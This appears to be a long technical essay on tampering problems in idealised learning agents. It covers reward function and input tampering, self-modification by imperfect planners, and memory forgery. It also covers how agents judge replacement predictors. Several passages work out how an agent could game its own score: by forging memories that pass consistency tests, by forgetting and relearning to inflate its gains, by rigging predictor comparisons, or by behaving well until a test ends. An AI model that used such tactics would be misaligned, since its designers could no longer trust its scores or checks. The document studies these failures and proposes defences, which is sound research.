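The paper that replaced this report, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), does consider changes to an agent's beliefs. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. If every path from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the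 agent's only reason to influence it is to get more information from it. A diagram can rule out a reason but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

They separated two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that calculates its reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, it changes the information the program receives, as with the delusion box. For a knowledge-seeker, the nearest equivalent of the reward function is the scoring prior and the formula that uses it.

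#### Protecting the reward function

One of their examples is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-seeker will set both rewards to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

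One remedy is for the agent to judge all future events with its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for his Gödel machine, a design that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. It has two versions:

- One version plans like the realistic agent of 2016. On the grid it stays away from the user and the tiles so that nothing changes its reward function, and it goes on gathering rocks.
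- The other plans like the ignorant agent, as if it would control all its future actions. It neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so it ends up gathering diamonds, as intended.

The 2021 paper is therefore less critical of ignorance of self-modification than the 2016 one. Everitt and colleagues now thought that the choice between ignorance and awareness depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The same choice would arise for a knowledge-seeker. In the lever box whose right lever also replaces the agent's code, the ignorant agent would be indifferent to which lever it pressed first. If it pressed the right one first, it would lose its second experiment.

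The other remedy is to make the reward depend on something the agent can't change. A "direct learning" agent treats the reward function the user intends as a hidden fact and uses the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under the paper's assumptions, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. But the agent never observes the intended reward function, so the designer has to specify how the feedback relates to it, and an error there can make the agent learn the wrong thing. The truth-anchored score works the same way and has the same weakness. It depends on the true hypothesis θ*, which the agent can't change by editing a file.

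A third design uses the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This might solve the problem of the engineer and the scoring prior. A knowledge-seeker could measure its gains from the prior that its engineers would have given it if it had never interfered with them or its files. Its score would then reflect their repairs but not its own forgeries. The agent would have to model its engineers well enough to predict those repairs, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such designs can require a lot of computation.

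#### Rewards calculated from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues consider countering input tampering with rewards calculated from the agent's whole history or, following Hibbard, from its beliefs. The second idea is more relevant here because a knowledge-seeking agent's score is also calculated from its beliefs.

They point out that a reward function that takes beliefs as input depends on how the agent represents them. One predictive model might express 90% confidence that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another expresses the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one model to the other, the reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. Similarly, if an update only swapped the order of the two entries in the battery file, a belief-change score that compared them by position would record 2.54 bits, although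 the agent's opinion of the battery was the same.

Their solution is to calculate future rewards from the beliefs that the agent's current predictive model would form from its future observations. Editing the model doesn't change those beliefs, so the edit itself adds no reward. An agent that foresees how a new model would change its actions may want to keep the old model, or to change the reward function to match the new one. An agent that ignores these effects has no reason to influence the model.

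A knowledge-seeker designed this way would have no reason to forge its beliefs, even with a belief-change score. The score would always compare beliefs that its present predictor would reach without tampering, and for those beliefs, the belief-change score and the truth-anchored score have the same average.

This conclusion depends on two conditions that are harder for a knowledge-seeker to meet than for an ordinary agent. One is that the reward function stays fixed. An ordinary agent's reward function is separate from its predictive model, so one can change without the other. For a knowledge-seeker, the condition amounts to having a protected scoring prior, because with a single copy of ρ, changing the model also changes the reward function.

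The other condition is that the predictive model is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The locked room that opened when a file contained the right numbers breaks this condition. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example, in which others can read an agent's reward function, so the agent changes it to convince them that it is willing to cooperate. They also leave goals that come from "intrinsic objectives", such as a desire for knowledge, to future work, so their claims don't directly cover a knowledge-seeker.

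### Agents that make small mistakes

These results assume an agent that always finds the best plan. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the 2016 model with a slightly flawed agent and found that the outcome depends on the type of flaw.

An ε-optimiser knows the right goal and has the right beliefs, but the plan it chooses may fall short of the best one by up to ε. If it can modify itself, the value it loses from step t onwards may be as large as

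min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. At step 1, the agent multiplies a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), so it can accept a large loss in the far future and stay within its small allowance, ε. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can earn at most 10 in total and may give up a thousandth of that. The possible loss then grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the full 10 by step 67.

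Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent can come close to this limit. An agent could plan a series of versions of itself, each replacing the one before, in which the first 66 always act perfectly and the rest always do the worst thing possible. Judged from step 1, this plan loses just under 0.01 in value, so an ε-optimiser may choose it, but from step 67 onwards it loses all the value that remains.

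Agents with imperfect knowledge do better in the long run than ε-optimisers. These agents always choose the best plan by their own beliefs, but their utility function, beliefs or discount factor is slightly wrong. With the same γ, an error of 0.01 in the utility function costs at most 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in each step's predictions costs at most about 1.65. The second loss is much larger than the ε-optimiser's initial 0.01, but neither loss grows with time, because the agent never adopts a successor that it considers worse. All these figures are for the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly.

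The exponential loss matters if the designer used discounting only to make planning easier, but not if the designer cares less about the future. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker has a more extreme version of this problem, because it counts only the moment m steps ahead. At step 1, it is indifferent to everything that happens after step m + 1. It could install code that works normally until then and presses the left lever forever afterwards, and equation (4) would give this plan the same value as leaving its code unchanged. So even an agent that plans perfectly and has perfect beliefs could ruin itself, depending on how it breaks ties. The 2016 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a constant discount factor, which gives an agent consistent preferences over time.

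### Knowledge as the goal

Tětek and colleagues assumed that an agent could have a small error in its beliefs without a large error in its utility function. But a knowledge-seeker's utility is calculated from its beliefs, and ρ(h) is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each observation, so small errors in those probabilities multiply.

Suppose the agent must choose one of two rooms for its next hundred steps. The lamp in the first room always stays dark, but the agent wrongly believes that there is a 1% chance of a flicker at each step, whatever else is true. The second room has a lever with two equally likely effects and nothing else to discover. If the agent spends the hundred steps in the first room, ρ(h) will be 0.99^100, or 0.37, so its utility will be 0.63. With correct beliefs, its utility would be 0. Beforehand, the agent expects a utility of 0.86 from the first room,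 because it thinks it may see some flickers, and 0.5 from the second. It therefore chooses the first room, where there is nothing to learn.

An error of 0.01 in its beliefs has become an error of 0.63 in its utility function. Their formula for utility errors then gives a possible loss of 1.26/(1 − γ), which is more than the agent could earn, so it no longer guarantees anything. But an agent with the same beliefs that couldn't change itself would choose the same room, so self-modification doesn't cause the loss. In this narrower sense, the difference between the two types of flaw still holds. Imperfect knowledge can greatly reduce a knowledge-seeker's utility, but the ability to modify itself doesn't increase the loss as long as the agent can't modify the beliefs themselves.

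Belief tampering removes that protection. Like Everitt and colleagues, Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent's beliefs don't depend on how it has modified itself. A perfect realistic agent that could alter its own beliefs would still have no reason to corrupt them, except for trades like the locked room. An ε-optimiser might accept a change to ρ that seems to do very little harm. If it has only one copy of ρ, its successor will use the altered version both to predict and to judge the next change. Errors in its knowledge could then build up along with errors in its planning, though no one has worked out how fast.

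It may also be hard for a real agent to have only the safer type of flaw. An agent counts as a perfect planner with imperfect knowledge only if a single mistaken ρ explains all its choices. An embedded agent can't add up the weights of all possible programs, so it has to approximate ρ, and its approximation may change from one step to the next as it runs out of time or memory. There may then be no single ρ by which all its choices are the best ones. In that case it is an ε-optimiser, whose choices are somewhat worse than they could be. A knowledge-seeker that someone could build would probably be of this type, and its losses could grow exponentially.

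## What if the agent can edit or lose its own memories?

A knowledge-seeker's score, −ρ(h), depends on both the scoring prior ρ and the agent's stored copy of the history h, so protecting the prior alone does not protect the score. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) works out what happens if the environment can rewrite that copy. It keeps the agent's code fixed to study memory on its own, and leaves the case where both can change to a companion paper on space-time embedding.

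### A memory that the world can rewrite

In this model, the environment returns an entire history at each step instead of a single observation, and that history becomes the agent's memory for the next step. If the lamp has just lit, an environment that leaves memory intact returns everything the agent remembered before, plus the press and the light, but one that tampers with memory can return any history at all. The agent assumes the history it receives is accurate and plans from it, much as people generally assume that nobody has altered their memories.

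Orseau and Ring call a history true if it meets two conditions, and counterfeit otherwise:

- The memory holds exactly as many pairs of actions and observations as there have been steps.
- Each memory begins with the whole of the previous one, so the record only grows, one pair at a time.

Their Theorem 1 states that an agent can prove that some histories are counterfeit. The agent can feed the remembered observations through its policy one at a time and compare the resulting actions with the ones in its memory. If any differ, the record has been changed.

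In the lever box, an agent that plans one step ahead always presses left first and then right, whatever the left lever does. A memory that begins with "right" must therefore be false. But if the true past is "left, light; right, dark", the false past "left, dark; right, light" passes the test, because the agent would have pressed the same levers either way. The test can detect a false observation only if it would have changed a later action, so it can't check the latest observation.

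Theorem 2 shows that this gives little protection, because the number of alterations can grow in proportion to time without the agent noticing any of them. The environment lets the agent add some entries to its memory normally, deletes the later half of them, changes the last remaining observation, and lets the agent continue. The agent really chose every action in the shortened record after the observations before it, so the record always passes. If the environment lets the agent add ten entries and deletes five each time, then after about 1,000 steps the memory holds about 500 entries and the environment has altered it about 100 times.

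Orseau and Ring point out that by editing the agent's memory, the environment may learn more from the agent than the agent can detect. An interrogator could ask a question, delete the exchange from the agent's memory and try a different question, as often as necessary.

### Fooling an agent that has a clock

Truncation fails if the agent has a reliable clock, because the number of memory entries must then match the number of steps. The forger therefore needs a complete false history of the right length. The agent can't produce one by living through it, because any step spent on the false history is missing from the real one, and vice versa, so the forger has to work out what the agent would have done.

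Orseau and Ring compared three agents under this condition, and again offered arguments where they had no formal proof.

Their Statement 1 is that an environment can fool the prediction-seeking agent any number of times. For example, a lamp could be always dark in one world and always lit in another. The agent soon predicts perfectly in either world, and from then on a program can calculate everything it will do. The environment keeps the lamp dark until that point, then gives the agent a full record of a lamp that has always been lit, including the actions the agent would have taken in that world. At the next step it gives back the dark record, and it keeps switching forever. A program that does this must exist, because it only needs to store in advance the actions from the early, unpredictable period, and there is a fixed number of these.

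Statement 2 extends this to the reward-seeking agent, which stops exploring in some environments and becomes predictable. An added exploration rule might let it eventually learn every environment, but it would still have to spend a growing share of its time collecting rewards. The same trick works if a forger can tell when the agent will be collecting rewards.

Encryption doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent can encrypt its memory only if the environment lets it write to that memory. Orseau told Muehlhauser that obscuring a memory, even in a natural brain, "can only delay memory hackers".

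Statement 3 is that an environment can alter a knowledge-seeker's memory only finitely many times if the record is to keep passing both the clock test and the action test. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program could always predict the agent's next action.
2. Take the true world and a second world that behaves the same whenever the agent does what the program predicts, but differently when it does anything else.
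3. The agent never does anything else, so it never finds out which of the two worlds it is in.
4. This contradicts Orseau's 2011 proof that the knowledge-seeker eventually does as well, by its own measure, as if it had known its environment.

So no program can predict the agent consistently, and a forger that can't predict the agent's actions can't fill in a false past.

Orseau and Ring noted that a forger might not need to predict anything if it could turn the real record into a false one by a mechanical change. Swapping every 0 and 1 wouldn't work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they did not rule out other transformations. One would work in the lever box, where the agent presses left and then right whatever it sees. A forger could swap "light" and "dark" among the observations and leave the actions alone. The actions of an agent with far more hypotheses would depend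 more on its observations, but nobody has shown that this would always reveal the forgery.

Statement 3 also depends on the agent being incomputable, a limitation that Orseau and Ring do not discuss. A knowledge-seeker running on a real computer is a program, so anyone with its code and a faster machine can run it ahead of time. The contradiction then disappears, because a computable agent cannot have learned to tell apart every pair of computable worlds. Someone with the code could write false pasts for a real knowledge-seeker as easily as for the other two agents.

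### When the agent is the forger

Orseau and Ring consider cases where the environment alters memories, as when a car accident causes amnesia or an adversary deceives an agent. They don't consider an agent that forges its own memories, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

Being hard to predict protects a knowledge-seeker only from memories forged by others. The agent has its own policy, so it can invent a series of observations, run the policy on them and record the resulting actions. The result is the history it would have had in a world that produced those observations. If the history has as many entries as the clock requires, it will pass both tests, and the agent will be unable to detect the forgery later. This works even for the incomputable agent in Statement 3.

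For an embedded agent, inventing a whole past might take as much computation as living through it. Small forgeries take much less, and changing only the latest observation requires no calculation, because no recorded action depends on it yet.

Suppose q2 is true and the agent has pressed both levers. Its real record is "left, light; right, dark", which leaves ρ(h) at 1/4. If the agent changes the last word to "light", only q4 fits, and ρ(h) falls to 1/8.

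A contradictory record, which brings ρ(h) to 0, would do better still if it passed the action test. The record "left, light; left, dark" would fail, because the agent, following its policy, would have pressed right the second time. But once the agent has pressed both levers, all its options are equally good and it breaks ties alphabetically, so its third press would be left. The record "left, light; right, dark; left, dark" therefore passes, although no program on the agent's list could have produced it.

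A designer could block this by also requiring that at least one hypothesis fits the record. The agent would then look for the least likely hypothesis and write the record that hypothesis predicts. In the lever box, this still lowers ρ(h) to 1/8, and with a prior like AIXI's, ρ(h) could go far lower.

Whether the agent has any reason to edit its memory depends on which record its score is based on. A planner like the one in equation (4) works from its own accurate history, so it gains nothing by writing a false one elsewhere. But Orseau and Ring also define an agent that knows its memory can change. Its utility at each step is u(o₍t₎), where o₍t₎ is the observation that becomes its next memory, and they leave u unspecified. If a designer set u to −ρ(m), where m is the content of the memory, the agent would do best by filling its memory with an improbable past.

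### Forgetting and relearning

An agent can also raise some scores without writing anything false, by deleting something it knows and learning it again. Suppose it presses left, sees the light and gains 1.42 bits. If it then deletes that entry, its beliefs return to the prior, so pressing left and seeing the light again gains it another 1.42 bits. The lamp did light, and the agent's beliefs are always correct given the evidence in its memory.

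An agent benefits from editing or losing its memories if its score is a running total. *VIME* (2016), which presents an exploration method for learning agents, describes a common way to build such a total. Planning directly for the most informative sequence of actions is difficult, so designers add the expected information gain at each step to the agent's reward and let an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm choose the actions.

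Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, showed when adding up gains makes sense. Let h be a history, h′ a longer history that begins with h, and h″ a longer one still that begins with h′. If g(h′ ‖ h) is the divergence of the beliefs after h′ from the beliefs after h, then

E[g(h″ ‖ h)] = g(h′ ‖ h) + E[g(h″ ‖ h′)],

where E is the average over the ways that h′ might continue. The proof relies on the fact that an agent's beliefs after its next observation, averaged over everything it might see, equal its beliefs now. After the left lever lights the lamp, for example, the agent gives q2 a probability of 2/3. Pressing right will make it certain of q2 with probability 2/3 and certain of q4 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. An honest agent can't expect to be moved in any particular direction.

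An agent that plans to forget knows how its beliefs will move. It has seen the lamp light, so it can predict that after the deletion its beliefs will go from the prior to 2/3 for q2 and 1/3 for q4, and that it will earn 1.42 bits. The formula doesn't cover this case because it requires each history to begin with the previous one, which is also Orseau and Ring's second condition for a true history.

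Even with a perfect memory, an agent's separate gains add up to its total gain only on average, as in the example of the battery meter's conflicting readings. Sun and colleagues illustrated this by drawing 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes and having a learner estimate the probabilities. The sum of the learner's separate gains rose steadily, while its total gain measured from the prior went up and down, and the two ended up far apart.

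The table compares three ways of scoring the lever box when q2 is true. The gains are truth-anchored, and the belief-change score gives the same numbers for the observations shown.

| What the agent does | Sum of gains from observations (bits) | Sum including losses from forgetting (bits) | Gain at the end, from the original prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses left and remembers | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
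| Presses left, then right, and remembers both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Presses left and forgets | 1.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses left 50 times, forgetting between presses | 70.8 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

An honest agent can get only 2 bits from this box. If the score counts only observations, the forgetful agent scores 35 times as high while learning less.

Truth-anchoring doesn't prevent this if the program calculates the score only when an observation arrives. The agent that swapped its two beliefs back and forth gained nothing on the truth-anchored score, because each gain cancelled an earlier loss. Forgetting also causes a loss, since the probability of q2 drops from 2/3 back to 1/4, but the program never records it. The total then grows with every cycle, even though each recorded gain is a real increase in the probability of the truth.

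The belief-change score isn't suitable for recording the loss, because forgetting would count as an infinite gain when the probability of q1 rises from 0 to 1/2.

Measuring learning once, at the end and from a fixed prior, removes the problem. It also gives the agent a reason to preserve its memory until then, since anything it has forgotten by the end will not count. The 2011 agent is scored this way, once, m steps ahead. But the memory used for scoring must be accurate, or the agent can go back to forging it.

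A designer might therefore keep a second copy of the history where the agent can't reach it, and calculate the score from that. The agent then couldn't raise its score by forging or forgetting memories, since neither would change the copy. But forgetting wouldn't lower its score either, unless it needed the memory to choose its next experiments, so it could end with an excellent score and an empty memory. A designer who wants the agent itself to know things would have to count only the information found in both its beliefs and the protected copy.

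*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) advises storing the complete record of an agent's observations: "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" The agent it describes keeps looking for better ways to compress this record, and the paper treats a compressed version as a simple explanation of the data. It estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about the data rate of a film. With the complete record, an agent could rebuild any belief it had lost. This solves the problem of limited storage, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting the record on purpose.

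### A forgotten program and a hidden key

Orseau's argument that a knowledge-seeker already knows what it plants in the world holds only while the agent remembers planting it.

Suppose an agent with a delusion box sets the box to show a light whatever the lamp does. It presses left, sees the light and deletes the instruction from its history. The remaining record, "left, light", looks like an ordinary press with the box switched off. If q1 is true and the lamp never lights, this record wrongly rules out q1 and gives q2 a probability of 2/3. The agent has in effect forged a memory, and its belief-change score is 1.42 bits, the same as for a real discovery. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if the agent knows which program the box was running.

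An agent could protect itself by distrusting its own memory. Suppose it knows that it sometimes deletes such instructions and thinks there was an even chance that it had told the box to show a light. A world where the left lever does nothing would then have produced the record half the time. The agent gives q1 and q2 a probability of 0.36 each, q4 0.18 and q3 0.09, and its gain falls from 1.42 bits to 0.09. So a knowledge-seeker that expects to deceive itself gains little by doing so. This works only if the agent still suspects itself after the deletion. If it can also delete the knowledge that it deletes things, the gain returns to 1.42 bits.

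The agent could also set itself a puzzle. It could toss a coin 20 times, seal the results in an envelope and delete its own record of them. There are 1,048,576 possible results, so it would gain 20 bits of information by opening the envelope. It could instead lock the results behind a code and guess the code, one attempt at a time. The gains would be tiny until the last guess but would still total exactly 20 bits, however lucky the agent was. Guessing is much slower, so an agent rewarded for each bit would prefer the envelope.

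This differs from relearning the left lever, because the agent can make a new puzzle each time. Measuring the gain from a fixed prior stops the agent from being rewarded twice for the same fact, but each envelope contains a new one. If the prior covers what the envelopes contain, an agent that remembers the contents of 50 envelopes at the end has gained 1,000 bits of true information.

The 2013 agent, KL-KSA, would have no interest in opening the envelope, even if it had forgotten the contents, because its hypotheses are about how the world works and they all agree that the coin is fair. A designer who wants an agent to learn particular facts, such as whether a battery is flat, can't use this defence so easily, because the envelope's contents are also a particular fact. If the score came from a protected copy of the history, the agent would score the bits when it tossed the coin and nothing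 more when it opened the envelope. It would then gain nothing by forgetting, but it would still have a reason to keep tossing coins, as the 2011 agent would.

Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credited Rayhawk with the related point that some things that are interesting under the compression principle don't interest people. A likely example is an encrypted message whose key the agent has hidden from itself. The message looks like noise until the agent finds the key, and then it suddenly compresses to almost nothing.

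### Choosing an action without a past to trust

An agent that doubts its memory can't simply plan from its history. Orseau and Ring found that it would sometimes have to act at random.

Their Theorem 3 describes a world that resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of its first two actions. From the third step on, the world gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its second one. Otherwise it gives no reward and resets the memory to that same state. A deterministic agent always acts the same way given the same memory, so it repeats its second action forever and gets no reward. An agent that chooses between two levers by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 1/2. If the world showed new pictures instead of giving rewards, a deterministic knowledge-seeker would never see one. AIXI is deterministic, and in the usual model, where its memory is safe, it doesn't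 need to randomize.

The test in Theorem 1 is harder to apply when an agent acts at random, because a random policy doesn't fix which actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring left open how such an agent could check its history. The agent could still calculate how likely its recorded actions were. If it chose between left and right by tossing a coin but remembered pressing left 50 times in a row, it would have good reason to be suspicious. But if a forger had also chosen the actions by tossing a coin, the record would look ordinary.

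The agent also needs a probability for each memory state, so that it can work out which environments are likely to have produced the one it has. It doesn't know how many steps have passed, and the same memory may occur many times. For an agent that only watches, in worlds without chance, Orseau and Ring proposed

ρ*(m) = the sum over all environments q of w(q) × (1/Γ) × the sum of γ₍t₎ over all steps t at which q produces the memory m.

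Here w(q) is the prior weight of the environment, γ₍t₎ is a weight that gets smaller for later steps, and Γ is the sum of these weights. Suppose the weights for successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent finds a memory of a lit lamp. One world gives the agent this memory at every step, so it assigns the memory a probability of 1. Another gives the agent this memory only at the third step, so it assigns the memory a probability of 1/8. If the agent thought the two worlds equally likely beforehand, it now favours the first by 8 to 1. The agent can do this calculation without knowing what time it is.

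The falling weights are necessary because probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many steps. But they favour memories that occur early, so more complex memories seem less probable. Orseau and Ring considered counting only the first time an environment produces a memory, which would remove the need for the weights, but they weren't sure that this would give the right probability.

The problem is harder if the agent acts. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do at the next step, when it has a new memory. But at that step it won't know what its previous memory was, so it will have to consider every earlier state that could have led there and what it would have done in each. Those earlier choices depend in turn on what it expected to happen next, so the calculation is circular and never ends. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its own past.

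Orseau and Ring's way out is to consider every sequence of actions that the agent could have taken under any policy, and to count all sequences of the same length equally:

ρ*(m) = the sum over all q, t and sequences of t actions that make q produce m, of w(q) × γ₍t₎ / (Γ × |A|^t),

where |A| is the number of possible actions.

This has an odd result in one of their own examples. In a "copycat" world, the agent's memory is a list of the actions it has taken. In a "static" world, it is the same string whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and finds a random-looking string of 20 actions in its memory. The copycat world would produce that string from only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of actions, and only at step 20. The static world would produce it every time, but the string has to be written into its program, which lowers its prior by about the same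 factor of a million. The weight for step 20 further reduces the probability of the copycat explanation, so the agent thinks it more likely that someone planted the string than that it is a faithful record of what it did.

Counting all sequences equally also discards what the agent knows about itself. Theorem 1 worked because the agent could tell which actions it would have taken, but here it treats its past self as if it had pressed levers at random. If the agent's code can also change, it can infer even less about its past actions, since an earlier version of itself might have chosen differently. Orseau and Ring mention this question but do not address it.

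They thought the problem was essential but possibly intractable, that their formula might be the best hope for solving it, and that there might be no perfect way to assign these probabilities. A reward-seeker in this position could still read its latest reward from its memory. A knowledge-seeker's utility is itself a probability, so the agent has no score until someone chooses how to assign the probabilities.

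## How could an agent tell a better predictor from a rigged one?

A designer could fix those probabilities permanently. But a finite agent has good reasons to change its predictor, and a rule against rigging the predictor may also keep the agent from improving it.

### Good reasons to change a predictor

The simplest reason is speed. A predictor that considers every program up to 40 bits long has to run more than two trillion of them. If the agent finds that programs longer than 30 bits hardly ever affect its forecasts, it can drop them and do about a thousandth of the work. Its forecasts will change slightly, though no observation caused the change.

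Another reason is limited storage. An agent that has tossed a coin 1,000 times, and is sure that the tosses don't affect each other, can replace the record with the counts of heads and tails. Its forecasts stay the same, but it can no longer check whether the order of the tosses had a pattern.

The agent may also need hypotheses that its initial prior left out. *Embedded Agency* warns that without the true hypothesis, an agent's posterior can swing back and forth forever. *Radical Probabilism*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, illustrates the problem with a coin. Suppose an agent thinks the coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The coin is actually fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent again gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and the next toss moves these probabilities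 to 2/3 and 1/3. The numbers will be equal infinitely often, so the agent's beliefs never settle.

Each of these moves away from 1/2 scores 0.08 bits of belief change. An agent that added up its scores would therefore collect bits from this coin forever without learning that it is fair. Adding the hypothesis of a fair coin would stop both the swinging and the flow of bits, so an agent that wanted a high total would have a reason not to add it.

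### A fixed scoring prior and a replaceable one

If a designer separates the two jobs of ρ and keeps the scoring prior fixed, the agent can improve its predictor but can't forge its score. However, it gets no credit for discovering anything the scoring prior gives zero probability.

Suppose the lever box has a faulty bulb that lights on the first press, whichever lever is used, and never again. This program, q6, is not one of the four that the agent considers. The agent presses left and sees the light, then presses right and sees no light. Of those four, only q2 fits, so the agent becomes certain that the left lever works and the right one doesn't. It has gained 2 bits by its own count and expects to learn nothing more.

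If the agent happened to press left again, the lamp would stay dark and q2 would fail too. Updating by Bayes' rule would then mean dividing zero by zero. The formula −ρ(h) would give the agent a perfect score, which no further experiment could improve.

An agent that can replace its scoring prior could add q6 with a probability of 1/16 and scale down the probabilities of the other four. After the first two presses, it would give q2 a probability of 0.79 and q6 a probability of 0.21, so it would have a reason to press left again. But being able to replace the prior also lets the agent decide, after making a discovery, how surprising that discovery was.

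| Scoring prior | Expected gain from pressing left again | Total gain for reaching certainty of q6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without q6 | 0 | Undefined |
| Replaced before the press, with q6 at 1/16 | 0.74 bits | 4 bits |
| Replaced after the press, with q6 at 2^(−1000) | 0 | 1,000 bits |

The agents in the last two rows end with the same correct belief and the same evidence, but the one in the last row claims 250 times as much information.

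A designer could decide in advance how to weight new hypotheses, for example with AIXI's rule that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The agent could then lower q6's weight by padding it with useless instructions until it was 1,000 bits long. To prevent padding, the designer would have to require the shortest program that does the same thing, and no general procedure can find that program.

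Reserving some probability for "something else" would keep the agent from being certain of q2, but "something else" makes no forecasts, so Bayes' rule can't determine how much an observation should favour it. *Radical Probabilism* points out that people do move probability to such a category after many surprises, even though it hasn't predicted the observations any better.

### Comparing predictors on the same observations

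A fixed prior and a replaceable one both judge a new predictor before the evidence is in. The agent could instead run the old and new predictors side by side and see which forecasts better. After n observations, the new predictor's lead in bits is

log₂ [P_new(o₁…oₙ) / P_old(o₁…oₙ)],

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the two predictors gave to those observations. This doesn't require anyone to know the true hypothesis, and neither predictor has to be in the other's prior.

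The agent can still cheat if it chooses the observations used to compare the predictors. Suppose it wants to install a predictor that changes the probability of a charged battery from 0.9 to 0.01, to earn the 3.21 bits of belief change. If the new predictor only has to do no worse than the old one, the agent can pass the test by doing nothing but pressing levers, because both predictors make the same forecasts about the lamp and will tie.

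If the new predictor has to do better than the old one, the agent can combine the forgery with a real improvement. For example, it can run a number generator whose output the old predictor has no time to work out, so the old predictor gives each binary digit a probability of 1/2. The agent has spent an afternoon calculating the next thousand digits and has written them into the new predictor, which gains one bit on every digit. The forged probability that the battery is charged is one ninetieth of the honest one, so the new predictor loses at most log₂ 90, or 6.49 bits, on meter readings, however many the agent takes, and seven digits are enough for it to score better overall.

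### Who should choose the data?

The agent shouldn't choose which evidence to test its beliefs against based on what would give it a high score. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar conflict in an imaginary agent with one part that wants accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first.

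An agent could test the predictors on whatever they disagree about most. Each predictor's own probabilities imply that it should win such a test on average, by the same inequality that made an honest agent expect to lose by forging its beliefs. Suppose the old predictor gives a 0.74 probability that the battery meter will read "charged", and the forged one gives 0.21. The old predictor's expected lead on one reading is 0.95 bits under its own probabilities, and the forged one's is 0.90 bits under its own. Reading the meter repeatedly would expose the forgery if the battery is charged.

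The same method can find the faulty bulb. After the first two presses, the original predictor gives a probability of 1 that pressing left again will light the lamp, while the one that includes q6 gives 0.79. The lamp stays dark, which rules out the original predictor. The agent has recognized a discovery that had zero probability under its first prior, without having to trust the new prior beforehand.

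A new predictor can also beat the old one by luck, particularly if the agent tries many. If the old predictor is right, the ratio P_new / P_old averages at most 1, so a single rival has at most one chance in 1,024 of getting ten bits ahead. But suppose an agent drafts 1,000 rivals, each making an independent random guess at the next ten tosses of a fair coin. There is a 62% chance that at least one will be entirely right and lead by ten bits. A designer would have to count every rival the agent considered, including those it discarded, and demand a larger lead when there were more.

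*Embedded Agency* raises the harder problem of whether a prior can anticipate flaws in proposals that have been optimised to look good to that same prior. An intelligent adversary might behave well until the test is over. A rigged predictor could match an unrigged one for 1,000 steps and start to forecast a flat battery at step 1,001, and no comparison made before then would reveal the rigging.

The observations must also come from somewhere that the predictor under test can't corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that state, so a corrupted state can give falsely high feedback about itself. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that gets its feedback about each state from other states can learn correct values even when some of the feedback is false. For a knowledge-seeker, this would mean testing the predictors with the delusion box off and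 keeping the record where neither predictor can edit it.

Even a fair comparison shows only that one predictor was more accurate about certain observations when they arrived. *Radical Probabilism* gives the example of a theorem prover that runs one step ahead of the observations. It scores very well because it has the right answer just in time, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a good estimate earlier.

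### Changes approved by proof

An agent could avoid relying on tests by requiring a proof that each change does no harm, as in the model by Fallenstein and Soares. Their agent has a fallback policy, which says what it will do by default, and a "suggester", a clever component that the designer doesn't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action, which may include rewriting the agent, and has to supply a formal proof that

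EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback),

where EU is the expected utility of an action after the observation o. A simple verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the proposed action a, and otherwise it takes the fallback action.

An agent runs into a problem when it wants to turn itself into a successor of the same design. The successor will act on whatever it proves, so the agent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal theory, that theory has to prove that everything it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if a theory can prove "if this sentence is provable in the theory, it is true", it can already prove the sentence. A theory that could prove this about every sentence could therefore prove anything. Fallenstein and Soares derive one consequence, which is that the agent could prove that its new fallback policy was the worst of all possible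 policies.

In a problem called the Löbian obstacle, an agent that reasons with an ordinary theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove that its successor is safe, so it can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite.

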